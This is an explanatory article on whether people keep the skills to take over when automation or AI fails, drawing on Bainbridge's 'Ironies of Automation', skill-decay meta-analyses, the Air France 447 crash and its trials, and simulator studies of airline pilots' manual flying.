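# Fallback human competence: could people still do the work if AI failed?

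## What fallback competence is and why automation wears it away

Fallback competence is people's ability to do a task acceptably when the automated system that normally does it is unavailable or when they cannot trust it. It is a subject in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together. The field's classic literature on the subject deals with chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. With AI, machines now also read scans, draft documents, write code and answer customers, so the people who may have to step in include doctors, clerks and programmers.

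When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it become the backup and stop practising. How much this matters depends on how fast they lose the skill, how often the machine fails, and how much harm poor performance would do.

### The terms, with one example

A courier uses a navigation app to find her way. Her fallback competence is her ability to reach an address across the city without arriving far too late when her phone is dead. Her route doesn't have to be as good as the app's. Manual reversion is the switch from automated to human operation, whether planned, as when she turns the app off for a familiar trip, or forced, as when the battery runs out at a junction. Her unassisted performance is how well she finds her way with the app off.

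A courier who knew the city by heart ten years ago and has followed a navigation app ever since may find that the knowledge has gone. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Her nephew, who got his licence last year and has never driven without the app, is an example of never-skilling. He didn't acquire the skill because the app did the practice tasks from the start. Being out of the loop is temporary, and happens when an operator monitors a system without acting and so loses track of what it is doing. Even if the courier still knows the city well, she may be unable to say which side of the river she is on after forty minutes of following the app. She can recover in a few minutes by looking around, whereas restoring a lost skill takes practice, and her nephew would have to learn it from scratch.

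Writers on medical education have added another term, mis-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes it as acquiring a flawed competency that passes for real learning. The nephew would be mis-skilled if he had memorised the app's roundabout route to the hospital and believed it was the only one.

"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, apply it to jobs that come to require less skill from people than they originally did. They count as deskilling a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the output of novices and low-skilled workers by 34% and barely helped experienced workers. The label applies even if none of those workers lost any skill. Deskilling a job can also deskill the worker, because, as Crowston and Bolici point out, a worker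 who feeds data to a computer instead of solving the problem loses the chance to build or maintain the skill. Fallback competence, though, depends on what the person can still do.

### Three ways an AI system can fail its users

An AI system can stop working, as in an outage. Someone can withdraw it through a ban, recall or shutdown. Or it can keep running when people can no longer trust its output.

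In an outage, everyone soon knows that the system is down. People have to take over with whatever skill they have that day, usually for a limited time. How quickly they must take over varies widely. An office can let letters pile up for a morning, but the crew of Air France flight 447 had to fly by hand as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

A withdrawal often comes with notice, so people can retrain, hire and rewrite procedures, and being out of the loop hardly matters. But the machine may never come back. A department that can rely on three veterans to get through one bad day cannot do a year's work that way, so coping with a withdrawal depends as much on how many skilled people there are as on how good they are.

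Users need the most skill when they cannot trust the system, because they must notice that something is wrong, decide to overrule the machine, and then do the task themselves. Noticing the problem often takes the skill that the machine has replaced. Writing about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that people identify a sudden breakdown fairly easily, but an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Language models often do not, since their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones. Tsim and colleagues cite recent work in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but stayed just as confident.

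### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that perhaps nobody has thought much about. The main ones are checking that the automatic system works correctly and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it does not.

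Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly fine control over the timing and strength of responses, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. If the output swings after he acts, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his correction was clumsy. Something has probably already gone wrong when he takes over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but he has less skill and more to do.

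Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, skills that later generations would not have. The term "never-skilling" for this problem came into use in medical education decades later.

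Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to understand what a process is doing before taking it over. Someone who runs a process by hand gradually builds a mental picture of its current state, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator answering an alarm doesn't have that time, and if they must act quickly, they act on minimal information.

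Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The owner also expects the operator to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

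Her remedies take time or money. Operators could take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. If they can't, they need simulator practice. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

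The five-page paper explains why fallback competence should weaken, but it reports no experiment of its own and doesn't measure the decline. One of its anecdotes suggests that the decline is not inevitable. At a plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### How fast unused skills decay

Psychologists have measured the loss of unused skills for over a century. They usually train people to some standard, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 such results after excluding 11 outliers. They expressed each loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the change in average score from the end of training to the second test, divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of −1 means that the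 typical person's score has fallen to about the 16th percentile of scores at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

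The losses are large, but they do not rise steadily with time, probably because studies with short and long gaps used different tasks. The article's abstract gives −1.4 for gaps of more than a year, but its results table gives −1.27, based on only three results.

Performance declined more on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75), and accuracy fell about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). People also did far worse when the second test took place in different conditions from the first (−2.07 against −0.94). That comparison rests on four results, but it matters because real emergencies seldom resemble training conditions. Another weakness is that 88% of the results came from laboratory studies.

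Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation, returned to the question with a much larger literature and a narrower subject, skills that involve bodily movement, from laboratory exercises to surgery and sport. Tatel and his supervisor, Phillip Ackerman, published the work as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They treated time as a continuous variable and found that the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month where studies measured accuracy, and by 0.06 where they measured speed or a mixture of the two. Half of what people had gained in training was gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. The dissertation gives the predicted losses at three-month steps up to two years, four of which appear here:

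| Months without regular use | Accuracy (*d*) | Speed (*d*) | Mixed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.77 |
| 6 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| 12 | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 |
| 24 | −2.12 | −1.66 | −2.07 |

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones because, of the 493 gaps in the dissertation's data, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Length of disuse also explained only about 14% of the differences between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects, found a milder average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relation with time. These studies support the general claim that skills fade without use, but they can't be used to predict when a given worker will become incompetent.

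Encouragingly, Tatel found that people kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones and complex skills better than simple ones, though these findings overlap because the real-world tasks were also more complex. Occasional chances to perform slowed the loss of accuracy, which supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a little hands-on work in every shift. Early studies also showed that people relearn a motor skill in far fewer attempts than they first needed. Relearning helps after AI is withdrawn, when there is time to practise, but much less in an outage, when the first attempt counts. Tatel's example is resuscitation, where the quality of the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

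How far any of this applies to AI is uncertain. The newer and better figures cover movement, while much of what AI takes over is reading, writing and judgement. The estimate for cognitive skills dates from 1998 and includes studies of people memorising nonsense syllables. Most of the experiments also tested people soon after they had learned a task, and a surgeon or accountant with twenty years' practice may forget more slowly. It is also unclear whether supervising a machine counts as disuse. A doctor who looks at every image the AI looks at gets some practice, though perhaps not in the skills that matter.

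### More automation, worse takeovers

Skills decay over weeks or months, but automation can make people worse at taking over much sooner. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, from machines that only gather or analyse information to machines that choose an action and carry it out. Higher degrees of automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But the more the automation had been doing, the worse people performed when it failed, and the less aware they were of the situation. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. This suggests that software that marks a suspicious patch on an image is less of a risk to fallback competence than software that recommends the treatment.

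The analysis covered only eighteen experiments and summarised them by statistical significance, so it gives the direction of the effect but no reliable estimate of its size. Short experiments are also better evidence about people who have lost track of a system than about people who have lost a skill over years.

A bad takeover is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, because the people involved may have been out of the loop, too few, or never trained. To tell whether skill was lost, someone needs to know how people performed unassisted before the machine arrived, or how similar people perform who never had it. The colonoscopy studies try to supply such a comparison by looking at doctors' detection rates with the AI switched off. While the machine works, the records measure the combined performance of person and machine, so a decline in the person's skill can go unnoticed until an accident,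 an outage or a deliberate test. It also matters whether people could regain the skill, how long they needed, and whether anyone was still able to teach them.

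## Air France 447: manual control after the autopilot disconnected

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected in cruise, and two copilots had to fly it by hand. Within a minute they had taken it outside the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally, and they never recovered. The ice that set off the emergency cleared in about a minute, and the engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots until impact.

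Searchers took 22 months to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. The BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second. Its *Final Report* (2012) is the fullest account.

### Speed sensors, stalls and control laws

An airliner works out its speed from pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and measure its pressure. The A330 has three, with electric heaters to keep ice out. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can clear them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the displayed speed, although the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually lasts a minute or two.

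The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose to reduce the angle, even though the aircraft is already losing height. At cruising altitude and Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound), the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off its stall warning.

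The pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings disagree too much, or fall by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law, which replaces this limit with a spoken stall warning. The icing therefore disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection at the same moment.

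### The last four and a half minutes

The captain, aged 58, had 10,988 flying hours. He left for his rest at about 02:02 UTC. The copilot who took his seat on the left was 37 and had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot on the right, who was the pilot flying, was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on the type. The autopilot had been on since about four minutes after take-off.

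| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The speed readings collapse. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect, and the control law changes from normal to alternate. The aircraft rolls to the right. The pilot flying says he has the controls and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law. The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds, from about 2.5 degrees in cruise. |
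| 02:10:27 | He tells the pilot flying to go back down. The pilot flying lowers the nose a little, but the aircraft keeps climbing. |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again after 29 seconds. It shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning sounds continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
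| 02:11:37 | The left-seat copilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
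| 02:14:17 | Ground-proximity warnings sound. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up, still falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute. |

The BEA ran a simulation of the first 54 seconds to separate the effects of the turbulence from those of the pilot's inputs. If the pilot flying had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have kept rolling gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed.

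In the drill for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch off the automatic systems, set a memorized nose angle and thrust, and then look up more exact values in a handbook. An aircraft with the right nose angle and thrust will fly at about the right speed whatever the display shows. Neither copilot called for the drill, although both had noticed that the speeds were wrong.

### What the crew had practised

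BEA's interim summary, *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), states that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in the unreliable-airspeed drill or in manual handling. Each had practised the drill once on the A330 simulator, the left-seat copilot in December 2008 and the pilot flying in February 2009, four months before the accident. But that exercise took place in the climb just after take-off, in normal law, and triggered no alarms. Air France and Airbus considered take-off the most critical case because the ground is near. At 35,000 feet the crew needed different pitch and thrust values and had to deal with several warnings, and the aircraft could stall. Arthur and colleagues found that people do much worse when conditions differ from those in training, and this applies here even though the training was recent.

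The only stall exercises the BEA lists for the pilot flying date from his 2004 qualification on the smaller A320. When he qualified on the A340 and A330 in 2008, the courses covered only the differences from aircraft he already flew. The A320 sessions taught him to recognise an approaching stall and counter it, and one covered flying in alternate law. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's analysis, pilots typically learned to respond to a low-altitude stall warning by applying full thrust and raising the nose. The pilot flying did the same near 38,000 feet, where only lowering the nose would have worked.

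It was also unclear when the drill applied. In September 2008 Airbus told Air France that pilots should perform its memory items only when safety was compromised, and that safety was not compromised in cruise. A pilot who remembered that advice could reasonably have concluded that losing speed readings at 35,000 feet was not an emergency.

### Startle, teamwork and a misleading cockpit

The BEA attributed the pilot flying's first, excessive pull on the sidestick to startle and the emotional shock of the autopilot disconnecting. He had already been anxious about the weather and had repeatedly wanted to climb above the clouds. But the investigators did not think startle explained why he kept pulling.

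Some of what the pilot flying saw may explain why he pulled the nose up. The flight director is a pair of crossbars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed, then came back several times because the crew had not switched them off, although the drill requires it. For ten seconds from 02:10:26 they showed guidance for a climb at 6,000 feet a minute, and from 02:10:47 until 02:11:40, as the aircraft stalled, for a climb at 1,400 feet a minute. An arrow on the speed scale, which predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, wrongly showed strong acceleration around the time the stall warning began. The pilot flying may have believed he was going too fast, and he later cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

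The stall warning was misleading. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but as a result the warning stopped when the stall became extreme and restarted when the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. It started ten more times after the captain returned. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, and no message on the systems screen clearly identified the problem. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA cites research on why people miss alarms, including evidence that pilots under heavy workload tend to trust their eyes over their ears when the two conflict.

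The crew also stopped working as a team. The captain left without giving clear instructions or dividing tasks between the copilots. He implied that the pilot flying would stand in for him, although the other copilot had more than twice the flying hours. Neither the regulations nor Air France provided teamwork training for two copilots flying without their captain. The left-seat copilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and said so, but he wasn't immediately aware of what his colleague was doing with the stick. He read out the system messages in no particular order, then spent much of the critical minute calling the captain. When the captain arrived, the aircraft was stalled, the speed displays were failing again and both copilots told him they had lost control, and he did not identify the stall either.

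### How other crews fared

The BEA studied thirteen other cases in which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and four of the cases were from Air France. In all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, though in one case the change was only temporary. The stall warning sounded in nine.

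All thirteen aircraft stayed within their normal flight limits. The crews generally held the cruise attitude or descended to gain a margin. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. All the crews got the autopilot back.

But none of the thirteen crews carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four never recognised that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The BEA also compared accounts from seventeen such events, two of which were among the thirteen. Crews rarely used the procedure and found the situation hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with everything else. Some said the procedure's title had put them off because it referred to doubt, when they were certain the speeds were wrong.

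The flight that most resembled Air France 447 took place on 12 November 2003, when an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost the use of at least two airspeed probes at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick fully back, and set off the stall warning several times. Each time they responded by pushing the nose down hard. The forces on board swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly below zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

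The BEA could study only events with usable data, so those events cannot show how often crews cope. Crews in those events commonly failed to use the drill, but it was not common for them to keep pulling up through a stall warning.

### Had the pilots lost a skill?

The copilots' records suggest that they had never been taught to hand-fly a large jet at cruising altitude, so the accident was probably not a case of skills lost over years of autopilot use.

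There is some evidence that pilots' skills had deteriorated. In 2006 an internal Air France commission reviewed incidents since 1985 and reported that the piloting abilities of its long-haul pilots, and of those who had trained from scratch as airline pilots, were sometimes weak. That finding alone does not show that their skill had declined, but the commission also noted a loss of common sense and general aeronautical knowledge. Long-haul flying offers few chances to practise. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours and 16 landings, and the left-seat copilot 204 hours and 9 landings. The left-seat copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to get the recent experience he needed to keep his qualification valid.

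Skill decay is more plausible for stalls in general, since pilots experience them in initial training, and the pilot flying had gained his first licence in 2000. It is even more plausible for the captain, who had practised a stall at 33,000 feet in a simulator in 1990, when he qualified on the Airbus A300, and in 1997 had done a session that covered both unreliable airspeed and flight at 35,000 feet. Nineteen years after the simulator stall, he failed to recognise a real one at about the same height. But the stall warning stopped within seconds of his return to the cockpit, so it is unclear whether his skill had faded or the cockpit misled him.

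The cockpit displays and warnings explain the crew's failure to recover better than they explain the stall. Other crews had similar aircraft, and in all thirteen cases the flight director bars also reappeared, but those aircraft never slowed enough for the stall warning to go silent. Once Flight 447 had slowed that much, almost the only signs of the stall were the aircraft's vibration and an altimeter falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

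The evidence is strongest for two skills the copilots had never been taught, hand-flying and the unreliable-airspeed drill at high altitude. Their case is therefore closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. It still fits Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot had taken away chances to learn these skills and simulator sessions had not replaced them. Missing training does not explain the whole accident. Thirteen other crews coped without using the drill, so startle, the division of roles and the captain's absence probably also mattered.

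The other crews' success also hid how fragile the fallback was. Air France interviewed most of the pilots who reported such events in 2008. Because those pilots had coped, the airline concluded that autumn that the problem did not immediately affect flight safety.

The BEA's 41 recommendations went to aviation authorities in Europe, the United States, Brazil and Senegal and to the International Civil Aviation Organization. They cover initial and recurrent pilot training, the relief of the captain, flight simulators, cockpit design, how airlines learn from incidents, flight recorders, air traffic control, and search and rescue.

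### The court cases

A central issue in the criminal case was how much the companies had known about the icing. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots reported nine losses of airspeed on A330s and A340s, seven of them with stall warnings. After the accident, the airline found six more that pilots had not reported as such. In November 2008 it sent its long-haul pilots a note about the events, but the note did not repeat the drill. In April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on the whole long-haul fleet. The first new probes arrived six days before the crash, but the accident aircraft still had the old type.

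Ten airlines had reported sixteen such incidents to Airbus between February 2005 and March 2009. Airbus classed the failure as "major", a category that did not require it to notify the authorities. The European Aviation Safety Agency reviewed the problem with Airbus and concluded in March 2009 that it did not need to make new probes compulsory.

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it went to trial in 2022. In 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter but held them liable under civil law. It found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. Prosecutors appealed. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Zougmore, 2026) reports that at the second trial, in autumn 2025, they asked for both companies to be convicted despite the pilots' errors.

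On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty and fined each €225,000, the legal maximum. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), an AFP report, the judges attributed the crash to faults that both companies had accumulated over a long period. They found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines. They also found that Air France had given its pilots training unsuited to the danger and had taken too little account of repeated icing incidents. TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, citing *Le Monde*, adds that the court found crews insufficiently prepared for stalls at high altitude.

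The court did not rule out piloting errors, but it held that the crew were not equipped for an extremely complex failure. The presiding judge said that they had reached the limit of their abilities and that nothing could be held against them. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The BEA, whose job is not to assign blame, had listed the pilots' inappropriate control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. The two accounts are compatible because the BEA was describing what the crew did, while the court was deciding who was responsible. The judgment supports the view that training was inadequate, but it doesn't show whether the pilots had once been better.

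According to *Vol AF447* (Dagouret, 2026), both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) said that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and that it wanted a review of the case's legal questions. By autumn 2026 there was no news of a decision, so the convictions are not yet final.

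## Airline pilots: tests of hand-flying and the rules that protect it

Investigators could not determine whether the pilots of Air France 447 had once flown better by hand. Researchers have studied whether hand-flying skill fades by testing other airline pilots in simulators with the automatic systems switched off. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Most pilots could still control the aircraft, but many struggled with the mental tasks of hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position.

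### Why aviation can measure these skills

Airlines already have most of what they need to test pilots' skills. A certified full-motion simulator reproduces one type of aircraft, so an instructor can give every pilot the same failure in the same wind, and it can record the flight in the same data format as aircraft recorders. Pilots are also tested regularly. For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Matthew Ebbatson added half an hour to the annual licence checks at a British low-fare airline.

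The approach to a runway provides a fixed standard for judging hand-flying. An instrument landing system sends two radio beams. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the glide slope shows whether it is too high or too low. The cockpit display marks the deviation in dots. European licensing rules allowed pilots to deviate from either beam by no more than one dot (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*). The limit was the same for a new copilot on a small jet and a senior captain on a large one.

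Simulator tests probably overstate pilots' skill. Ebbatson warned that people perform better in a simulator than they would in a real emergency, and his pilots had warmed up on the licence check. A US study of 30 airline pilots, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, instead used "first look" data, from manoeuvres flown without a briefing.

### Recent practice and total experience

The 66 pilots in Ebbatson's study flew Boeing 737s, mostly on domestic and European routes. In the simulator they flew with one engine shut down and without autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director. They had to slow down, line up with the beams and follow them down through cloud in a shifting crosswind. The cloud reached lower than the weather report had said, so they had to fly a missed approach, breaking off the approach and climbing away.

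An examiner graded each flight and judged that 78% of the pilots flew well enough to meet the airline's goal. The other 22% were only tolerable, meaning they did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights and disagreed with the first about only one. None of the pilots had failed the licence check they had just taken, so it had not identified the weak ones.

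Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but recent hand-flying did. Pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the previous month held a steadier speed on the approach and moved the controls less, although the average was only three approaches. The correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after Ebbatson allowed for total hours. Speed matters because many fatal accidents that investigators attribute to poor handling involve a loss of speed control. Pilots with long experience on older, less automated airliners used the controls more smoothly at some stages, but did not fly more accurately.

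These results have two weaknesses. Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures, and chance alone would make several of them look significant, though the link with speed was among the strongest. Pilots also have some choice in how often they switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often for that reason. Practice would then explain less than the correlation suggests. Ebbatson and three colleagues published this work in *Ergonomics* in 2010.

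Ebbatson expected a stronger effect among long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, and suggested testing them. Andreas Haslbeck and his colleagues in Munich ran such tests in 2011 and 2013 with a major European airline. The airline picked the pilots at random and put the test on their duty roster, because volunteers tend to be better than average.

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul copilots. In a simulator, each pilot had to abandon a first landing attempt at Munich. The autopilot then failed, and the pilot flew the second approach by hand, without the flight director. At some point, seven captains (26%) and two copilots (7%) were more than one dot off a landing guidance beam on their display, which would have failed them on an official test.

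The captains were on average 20 years older than the copilots, so this comparison cannot separate lack of practice from age. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann widened it to 126 pilots by including short-haul captains and long-haul copilots:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
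| Short-haul copilots (Airbus A320) | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul copilots (A340) | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul copilots and had left flight school earlier, but they landed about seven times as often. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots followed the beams less accurately, and that route type predicted accuracy better than any other factor they examined. Recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

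The long-haul pilots also flew a different aircraft, the A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licensing limits are the same, but the researchers accept that the aircraft may account for some of the gap. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the 126 flights and found that short-haul pilots more often kept correcting small errors, while long-haul pilots more often flew a smooth path slightly to one side of the beam. The long-haul technique may reflect lost skill, or it may be a sensible way to fly a heavier aircraft.

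### Hand control and the thinking behind it

Research from before the automated cockpit suggests that some flying skills last longer than others without practice. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, picture where the aircraft was and recognise abnormal situations. Arthur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled results for skills in general.

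*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the same split appears in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to machines. The researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine orders but offered no advice. Only two of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none still practised navigating by radio beacon.

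The pilots' hand control was mostly sound. On the descent towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without autopilot or flight director, against 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worst in the missed approach when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on. They then missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, against 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves. Casner and colleagues had already suspected from the descents that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off.

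The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
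| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to use the beacons, but they went wrong because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

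The experimenters also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't respond correctly. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When a heading indicator drifted, only 9 worked out what was wrong.

The last failure resembled the one on Air France 447, except that every speed reading in the cockpit stayed wrong. All but one of the pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France pilot should have done, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Those who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better, perhaps because such training covers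 only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But easily distracted pilots might do worse on both measures without having lost any skill.

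The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the decline in their navigation is an inference from their weak performance and their recollection of thorough early training. The percentages are also rough because the sample was 16 paid volunteers. But the errors were large, and the pilots made them in a simulator with little else going on.

Casner's and Haslbeck's teams measured hand control differently, so their conclusions seem to conflict. Casner's team counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's measured every small deviation from the beam. A pilot can lose some precision and still pass Casner's coarser test, a condition Casner's team called "rustiness".

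### The safety record and the risk of practice

Airline accidents have become much rarer per flight over the decades in which automation spread, though better engines, warning systems and training also contributed. An airline that cut back on automation to preserve its pilots' skills could easily make its passengers less safe. The US Transportation Department's inspector general accepted in a 2016 audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, that airlines had long used automation safely, and cited an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that crews use it for 90% of flight time.

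Flying can become safer while pilots' fallback skills get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots have to take over in an emergency once in 100,000 flights, and that lack of practice raises the share of takeovers that end in a crash from 1% to 2%. That adds one crash per ten million flights. If the same automation prevents one crash per million flights, it prevents ten for each one it adds. The overall accident rate falls even though crews handle emergencies worse, so researchers can't tell from that rate whether skill has declined or how many more lives better-practised crews would save.

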